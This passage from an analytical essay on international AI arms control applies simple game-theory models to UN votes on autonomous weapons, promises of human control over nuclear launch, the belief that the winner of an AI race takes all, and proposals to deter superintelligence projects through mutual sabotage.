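| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Russia, the United States and Israel against; China and Türkiye abstained |

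Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the countries that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained, and the United States is not among them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that the United States voted against the 2025 resolution. The text had not become more demanding. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to every country, while the 2025 one only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges," which disappointed Stop Killer Robots. The more obvious change between the two votes was that Trump had replaced Biden as president.

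A vote in favour committed a government to very little. The 2025 resolution called on the Geneva experts to finish a set of elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiations," so a country could support it while opposing a ban. The number of votes in favour has also barely changed. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, one fewer than in the committee's first vote three years earlier.

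China has abstained each time, and its stated position is easy to misread. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva said that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. They did not offer to stop developing or producing them. A Chinese working paper from the same month gave five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- No human takes part at any stage of their operation.
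- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions or targets.
- They can learn and extend their own abilities beyond what humans expect.

In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and banning only the unacceptable ones. Its definition of "unacceptable" covers only weapons that can't be stopped once activated, so it would exclude a drone that chooses its own targets but that its operator can call back. China could sign such a ban while giving up almost nothing, because no army wants a weapon it can't stop.

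### How the 2026 conference avoided the word "negotiate"

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations. In August, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, joined the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross in warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In early September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step toward possible treaty talks.

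Russia held up the agenda on the first day of the conference, a delay that Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes to a dispute over the rights of observers. Guterres told delegates in a video message that a binding agreement should include "clear prohibitions and restrictions," according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

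*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters weakened this proposal during the last night. They gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements." At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions," without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "including prohibitions and restrictions," although that phrase nearly repeats the convention's full title. By half past three, supporters had dropped the phrase and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate." Other delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

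The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already covered these weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as a third opponent. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward," but the Red Cross committee regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate.

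Løvold, who wants a treaty, concludes that its supporters will have to pursue one outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW did this in 1997, when they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in a separate treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind most countries and still leave out those that build the most advanced of these weapons.

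The United States and Russia both wanted to keep this text weak. That looks more like Deadlock than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because there is no sign that either government wanted a binding ban and rejected it only because it expected the other to cheat. If so, neither would have changed its position if the other had renounced the weapons unilaterally. This is untested, because neither has done so. Smaller countries have renounced the weapons for years, but no government with an advanced programme seems to have changed course in response.

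### What the public will accept

Campaigners for a ban often cite polls. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons. Later Ipsos polls found that about six in ten people across more than two dozen countries did too. These figures have some legal relevance because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of the public conscience." Campaigners can therefore argue that a weapon the public finds abhorrent is already unlawful.

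Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, suspected that people had answered those questions without thinking about when a country might want the weapons. He ran two survey experiments on Americans, giving randomly chosen groups different information before asking their opinion. In one, support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly among people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In the other, people were much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

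In Horowitz's first change, a rival has the weapon, which increases *L*, the loss from holding back alone. In the second, the weapon saves soldiers' lives, which increases *b*, the benefit of having it. The first result resembles American opinion on the nuclear freeze, which most people wanted only if it was mutual. Poll majorities against autonomous weapons are therefore weak evidence of what voters would accept once a president told them that Russia or China already had such weapons.

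Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, later tested three objections to autonomous weapons in an experiment with a large sample of Americans. They varied what people read about accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated systems. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity mattered. Amodei's objection was also about reliability. Unlike an objection based on dignity, such objections could fade as the technology improves.

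Both studies asked Americans about imaginary situations. They can't show what Russian or Chinese citizens think, or whether their governments would care.

### How the war in Ukraine raised the value of autonomy

When the campaign to ban autonomous weapons began, its organisers could describe them as a threat that governments still had time to prevent. The war in Ukraine made these weapons useful, because both armies rely on small drones that pilots steer by radio and jam each other's radio links. A drone whose software can follow a target by itself can complete its attack after losing contact with the pilot.

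In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. In most of these attacks a person still chose the target and the software flew the drone only for the last stretch, so many governments would not call it an autonomous weapon. But the same software, with a camera that can recognise tanks, could soon choose targets too. By November 2026 Deen was reporting growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars.

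The campaign was trying to raise the perceived harm of these weapons while the war raised their perceived benefit. In the worked example, with harm at 15, raising the benefit from 6 to 10 turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Support for a ban can therefore fall even if the campaign convinces governments that the weapons are as dangerous as it claims.

Voting patterns offer some support for this explanation. Fifteen countries abstained in the Assembly in 2024, including Ukraine and five countries on or near NATO's eastern edge (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania). Of these six, only Poland abstained again in 2025, although the war continued. The other five may have abstained in 2024 because they disliked the New York talks that the resolution created, rather than limits on the weapons.

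Landmines provide clearer evidence that a threatening neighbour can undo a ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had already given up landmines, but in 2025 they moved to leave the 1997 treaty banning them. They wanted the weapon back because they thought they might have to fight Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

### The arguments for and against a ban

Armed forces have several reasons to want autonomous weapons besides their resistance to jamming. Missile defences sometimes have to react faster than a person can. One soldier could supervise many machines instead of steering one, and fewer soldiers would have to go near the enemy. An article in Lawfare presents advances in autonomy as part of America's advantage over authoritarian rivals, which China is trying to erode. On this view, a ban that democracies kept and their rivals broke would leave the democracies worse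 off than no ban. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues on moral grounds that machines, which feel no fear or anger, might one day commit fewer war crimes than soldiers.

Cheating would also be hard to detect. A remotely controlled drone can look identical to an autonomous one, and a software update could turn it into one. A ban would share this problem with the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union signed and secretly broke.

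Campaigners reply that a commander who doesn't know what a machine will attack can't judge whether the attack is lawful, and that nobody may be answerable when it kills the wrong people. Most favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot adequately control, and regulate the rest, so ships could keep their missile defences. The 2025 First Committee resolution also listed dangers to the countries that own the weapons, including an arms race, wars started by miscalculation, and the spread of the technology to armed groups.

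A government deciding whether to accept a ban probably cares most about the dangers autonomous weapons pose to the states that own them. An AI catastrophe would harm both rivals, but most of the people an autonomous weapon kills by mistake will live in another country. A defence ministry can agree with campaigners about the suffering and still see very little of it as harm to its own side. Accidental war would harm both sides, and it was the subject on which American and Chinese leaders found some common ground in Shenzhen.

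### Why blinding lasers were easier to ban

Campaigners' favourite precedent also comes from the CCW, whose members adopted a protocol in October 1995 that banned the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had hardly used such weapons, but a Chinese company had offered one for sale that year, and the US Army was developing a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but it changed its policy shortly before the conference and cancelled the rifle laser soon afterwards. China also accepted the protocol. The protocol has succeeded without inspections, so campaigners can also cite it when critics object that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons.

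*A Theory of International AI Coordination*, citing Garcia and Herz, gives the ban on blinding lasers as an example of governments acting together to prevent a harm before it happens. Fear of that harm was certainly part of the reason for the ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch drew attention to the prospect of soldiers returning home blind, which any army could expect to happen to its own troops.

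But the ban also took very little away from armies, which could already shoot the people they would have blinded. The protocol still allowed the lasers that armies valued most, for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if those sometimes damaged people's eyes. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, and the ban on blinding lasers isn't one either.

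Autonomous weapons have only partial substitutes. Both armies in Ukraine have flown drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, but the cable limits their range and each drone still needs a pilot.

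## Human control over nuclear launch

The governments with the most advanced autonomous weapons have refused to give them up, but several have promised that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this promise in 2022, and the United States and China made a similar statement in November 2024. Two years later, the American treasury secretary claimed that Trump and Xi had extended the principle to military decisions in general. China does not seem to have confirmed this.

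### From policy to law

In June 2022 the British Ministry of Defence promised to keep "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. At a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that summer, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

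That October, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* repeated the American promise to keep a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments was law, and each government could change its own policy at any time.

In 2023, four members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill that would have barred the government from spending money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it never became law. In December 2024, Congress enacted a milder provision in its annual defence act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions,"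 but it contains no prohibition or penalty. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, overstates its force in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by announcing that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence act that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Liang describes the House committee's draft as less detailed and more deferential to the Pentagon. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (ExchangeMonitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, 2026), and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two versions. A ban will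 bind the Pentagon only if the act that the president signs includes it.

### What Biden and Xi said in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words. This matters because the two governments' accounts often differ, as they did after their 2026 summits.

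Neither president signed anything. The sentence doesn't define human control or mention AI, although both governments included it in their remarks on AI.

| Step | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French promise, 2022 | Informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Policy that each government can change |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching public statements, no signed text |
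| Section 1638, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute, no penalty |
| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Binding if enacted |

### Why the promise costs so little

A government would hand a launch decision to AI mainly to save time, but the United States has little need to do so. The 2022 review concluded that a president would have time to deliberate fully in the most plausible scenarios, because American forces can survive an initial attack and still retaliate. Leaders also have an obvious reason to keep this power for themselves.

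As an invented example, suppose automating launch is worth *b* to the state that does it, and each automated arsenal adds 10 to the harm each side expects from a war that starts by mistake. If both keep human control, each gets 0. The example includes no penalty for falling behind, because a state whose submarines can survive a first strike loses nothing by giving its leader time to think.

| Value of automating | A's choice | B keeps human control | B automates | Result |
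|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | Keep human control | 0, 0 | −10, −9 | Human control is dominant |
| | Automate | −9, −10 | −19, −19 | |
| *b* = 15 | Keep human control | 0, 0 | −10, 5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| | Automate | 5, −10 | −5, −5 | |

Whenever *b* is below 10, each state does best to keep a person in charge of launch whatever its rival does, so it can promise to do so without trusting anyone. Renouncing germ weapons was very different, because the Soviet Union could hope to gain by being the only one that still had them.

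The low value of automating also makes verification less important, because a state with *b* = 1 has no reason to cheat. A state with *b* = 15 would have a reason, and nobody could catch it because verification is close to impossible. No nuclear power will let a rival's inspectors read the software in its command bunkers. Even if one did, the inspectors couldn't tell whether an officer who approves the computer's recommendation has thought about it.

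The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear launch. It feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, and in the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter. Officers would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the communication links to the leadership failed, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker. Soviet planners considered leaving out the crew but decided against it.

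Perimeter also complicates the case against automation, because a partly automatic system could make a mistaken war less likely, rather than more likely as the example above assumes. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning.

### Whether the American promise persuaded China

The order of events suggests that American diplomacy helped to produce the Lima statement. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promises. China did not agree at first. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), from a briefing after the Lima meeting, records a reporter saying that Beijing had recently refused to sign a text from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. When reporters pressed Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser,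 on whether China had changed its position, he said that the two sides had not had this agreement at their summit in Woodside, California, a year earlier. He wouldn't comment on China's reasons.

According to the U.S. Institute of Peace, China made such a statement for the first time in Lima. The 2022 U.S. policy was probably necessary for the joint statement, because the United States could hardly have asked China for a promise it had not made itself.

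It is much harder to argue that the American promise changed what China did with its weapons. There seems to be no public evidence that China had planned to let a computer launch its missiles. China also says it would never use nuclear weapons first, so it has less need to launch quickly, and the Communist Party closely guards its control of the armed forces.

China's earlier reluctance may have been more about discussing nuclear weapons with Washington at all than about human control. The 2022 review described Beijing as reluctant to discuss practical steps to reduce strategic risks, and in July 2024 China suspended arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. If so, both governments already wanted human control, and by November China had become willing to say so alongside the United States.

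AI may not have been the main worry. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, links the sentence to concern about Russian nuclear threats. On that reading, Xi's agreement was also a mild rebuke to Moscow.

### Russia's absence

Russia does not appear to have made a matching promise. It may see more value in automation than the other nuclear powers do, since it inherited both Perimeter and the Soviet fear of losing its leaders in a surprise attack. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. But Russia could probably promise human control without changing the system, since a crew that decides whether to launch would satisfy that promise.

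A person would order the launch of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is developing, but the drone would then have to steer itself across an ocean, perhaps without contact with its commanders. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it doesn't settle what the drone may decide on the way. The Senate committee's wording comes closer to settling this because it covers detonation as well as launch.

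Without Russia, the promise does not cover one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. In the example, Russian automation would not give the United States or China a reason to automate too, even though it would raise the danger to everyone.

### Warning and advice short of launch

All these promises leave room for AI to influence the person who decides. In Section 1638, Congress welcomed that influence because it thought AI could strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications and make planning more efficient. The 2022 American policy does require a human in actions that inform the president's decision. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on doesn't mention the information behind a decision, so a president who approved a launch because an AI had mistakenly reported an attack would be complying with it.

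On 26 September 1983, less than a month after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

The odds supported Petrov's judgment, since nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. An alarm then has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to about 9 percent. Most alarms would still be false, but officers would have seen far fewer of them and might be much more willing to believe the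 system.

The value of human control depends on how fast a government plans to respond to an attack. The United States doesn't rely on launching while under attack, though it keeps the ability to do so. The Pentagon has reported that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike," in which it would launch when warned that an enemy's missiles are coming. A Chinese leader who followed that plan would have minutes to judge an alarm, and might do little more than accept the automated warning.

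### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader agreement on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the Trump administration's term for AI), and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions." He then said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

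These are different commitments. If people must be involved in "any" military decision, the rule might forbid missile defences that fire without human approval. If it applies only to major operations, each government can decide what counts as major, and an army could let thousands of drones pick their own targets once a general had approved the attack. Either version would cover a nuclear launch.

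The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm it. Xi was stating a general aim, and Xinhua did not report that either president had agreed to anything on military decisions. After Lima, by contrast, the Chinese foreign ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) recorded both the nuclear promise and a shared view that governments should be prudent in developing military AI.

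More than a week after Bessent spoke, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent may well have accurately described what the presidents said to each other. But a broad limit would require both armies to give up far more than the nuclear promise does, and the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons that same month.

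### A foundation, or a promise about nothing

Sullivan gave reasons for both views of the Lima statement at the same briefing. He said the two countries had to start somewhere, with basic principles, and build from there. He said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

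On this view, the statement was useful practice because it gave officials their first agreed sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. Their successors could then try to define "human control" or apply it to warning systems. If China confirmed Bessent's account, that would be the first sign that the principle was spreading.

Little has been built on the agreement so far. Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance Trump would carry it forward. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not include nuclear launch among the outcomes of the September 2026 summit. The ministry does say that the two militaries intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which might be a natural place to address nuclear launch.

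Earlier statements of principle have been followed by both cooperation and conflict. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war must never be fought, and two years later they signed a missile treaty. The leaders of Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France repeated the declaration's wording in January 2022. Less than two months later Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine and put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert.

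The sceptics are right that the Lima statement restricted nothing that either side is known to have planned. It is therefore very weak evidence of whether Washington or Beijing would accept a limit on AI development, since a government determined to win the AI race would have promised human control over nuclear weapons as readily as one that wanted to slow down.

A promise about warning or targeting would be more informative, because armed forces want AI for those jobs. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (2026) proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. She introduced it in the U.S. Senate eight days before the Armed Services Committee finished its draft. The committee adopted the ban on AI launch decisions but left out the one on targeting.

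## Weakening the belief that the winner takes all

A government that expects the winner of the AI race to take everything has a strong reason to keep racing, however much it fears an accident. Researchers can try to weaken that reason by arguing that coming first would not bring lasting dominance. A rival can weaken it by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to finishing, so that nobody can count on succeeding. In the formal models, shrinking the winner's advantage made a joint pause possible without increasing anyone's fear of an accident, but real governments have been harder to influence.

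### Why coming first might be decisive

Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage." On this account, AI that matches human researchers would take over AI research and produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Those systems would then speed up research in every other field, including weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with far better technology beat a large Iraqi army in weeks. A lead in superintelligence might give a much larger advantage than the coalition had, perhaps enough to disable a rival's nuclear forces.

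In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect the danger to come from AI improving AI, which they call an intelligence recursion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) are less concerned with any particular superweapon than with the ability to keep inventing new ones faster than anyone else.

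The United States' monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a discouraging precedent for states that hope to win an AI race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) points out that the monopoly brought the country unparalleled influence, but was followed by an arms race that put it in greater danger than ever. People who believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage can reasonably reply that the precedent doesn't apply, because AI might be able to improve itself and atomic bombs couldn't.

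### Why it might not be

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the claim about nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear power safely, a state would have to destroy almost all of that power's weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race would keep its independence.

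In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe about the technology. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its missiles may still attack first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any state could get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. To dominate a rival at level 15, a state may need to be at level 30, rather than level 16 as people who favour racing seem to assume. The rival could stop the gap from growing that wide by stealing the leading model, training its own model on the leader's outputs, or sabotaging the leader's data centres. Very fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would win.

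They trace the effect of their arguments through four payoff matrices. The table uses the same notation as before, with each side's own choice listed first.

| Argument added at each step | CC | DC | CD | DD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
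| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Racing is never worse, and sometimes better |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag Hunt |

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking is enough to show a problem in the third row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy there. Yet a state in that position loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains by racing if its rival races too, so it should race unless it is certain that its rival will hold back. In their matrices, doubt about a decisive advantage makes a deal possible only when combined with the benefits of cooperation.

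The paper could have made a stronger case. It notes in a footnote that losing is less terrible if winning is not decisive, but it leaves CD at 0 throughout. If CD were 1.5 in the third row, a state would do equally well by holding back or racing when its rival holds back, and better by holding back when its rival races. Reassuring leaders about coming second may therefore do more good than merely making victory look less attractive.

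### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Other sceptics think the race is about the wrong thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals, banks and armies will also need time to test AI and reorganise around it, however quickly the models improve.

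The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reached a compatible conclusion by studying earlier industrial revolutions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, which required many ordinary engineers. Germany led the United States in the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at spreading machine-based manufacturing and became the leading economy. Ding and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to armed forces in 2023. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite their work for the view that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, since military strength still depends on having many drones and other weapons.

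All this evidence comes from technologies that people had to install. AI that could do the work of engineers might spread itself much faster, although somebody would still have to build the factories. The historical cases also took decades, so they provide little evidence about whether a state could do irreversible damage to a rival in the first few months.

Leaders who accepted Ding's argument might still compete, but over how widely their countries use AI. That would be a safer contest, because a government can help hospitals and small firms adopt existing models without anyone building superintelligence. Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) makes a related case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He describes a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that lost the sprint to advanced AI could still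 pull ahead if it coped better with that damage.

### How a small gap can calm a race or intensify it

The gap between the leading states has been fairly small. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* put China about six months behind the United States. One possible reason, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, is that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up.

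An estimate of the gap can miss models that companies hold back from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Having an equally good model also doesn't make a country equally powerful. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models, because it could run fewer copies.

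If progress stays roughly steady, a six-month gap should make rivals less afraid of losing the race, because the winner would gain only a brief advantage and the loser could expect to have similar capabilities within the year. Followers may also catch up largely by copying the leader, in which case they would slow down when the leader did, making it less risky for the leader to pause.

Suppose the leader automates its research and progress becomes ten times faster. Six months would then bring as much progress as five years did before, and a follower that automated only at the end of that period would start far behind. A government that expects this has reason to race hardest when the two sides are close, since either could still pull far ahead. The same six-month estimate can therefore support both views, and leaders will interpret it according to what they already believe about automated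 research.

### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

American officials often describe AI development as a race. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. But the plan mostly describes the race as a contest to have "the largest AI ecosystem," which would let the winner set standards and gain economic and military benefits. This resembles competition for market share more than an attempt at permanent dominance.

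Spending is also ambiguous evidence of a belief that the winner takes all. In January 2025 Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, but the money was to come from private companies hoping for a profit. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls diverged from the security response he had expected. Trump allowed the sale of advanced chips to China, though his government later tightened the rules again. He probably would not have allowed it if he thought that a small lead in AI would decide the fate of the world.

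China's plans put more emphasis on using AI. Its 2017 strategy aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 90 percent adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2030. A state-backed AI investment fund launched in January 2025 had about $8 billion, far less than Stargate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to artificial general intelligence. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This evidence could miss secret programmes, and Chinese companies may hold different views from their government.

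Arguments may have had some influence, though mainly in favour of racing. People in American policy circles reportedly read Aschenbrenner's essay, and the commission made its recommendation five months after he published it. But the commission had worried about Chinese technology for years, so it might have made the same recommendation without the essay. The sceptics have had no comparable success, and Trump was still saying in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that American racing could draw China in and so become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

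### The missile gap

The United States has raced before to catch up with a lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of photographs from spy flights, but he could not publish the photographs. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

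In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. By September, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the real number was probably lower.

The build-up continued after McNamara's remark. In March 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build land-based Minuteman missiles twice as fast. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. Some White House advisers had thought a much smaller force would be enough, but McNamara reportedly told Kennedy that Congress would not accept one. Desmond Ball's history of the programme, *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), gives a large role to this kind of bargaining between the White House, Congress and the armed forces.

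Correcting the mistake also affected Moscow. In October 1961 the Pentagon's deputy chief, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. His speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff and reminded Soviet leaders that they were losing. Many historians think this weakness helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. The Soviet Union then began a large build-up.

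A race that begins with a mistaken belief can therefore continue after the belief is corrected, because by then companies, officials and politicians have their own reasons to keep going. An AI race may be even harder to slow by correcting beliefs, because companies that build data centres expect to make money from them whether or not China is racing. These companies also have a strong incentive to keep talking about China when they want permits or lighter regulation.

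### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that winning the race could be decisive, and try to make winning unattainable. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name modelled on mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would disable the project before it succeeded. It would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Because both sides would know this, neither would try to build superintelligence.

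For the threat to keep the peace, states must be able to see dangerous projects and distinguish them from ordinary commercial services. The projects must stay vulnerable, and each side must understand roughly what the other won't tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend clear escalation ladders, inspections, and data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage, which would leave some of each state's most valuable property exposed to its main rival.

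Suppose, for illustration, that a state values winning at 10 and would lose 5 if sabotage stopped its project, both relative to holding back from the start. Racing is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 67 percent chance of succeeding. If the state values winning at 30, that threshold rises to 86 percent. The states that expect the most from winning are therefore the hardest to deter with the threat of sabotage.

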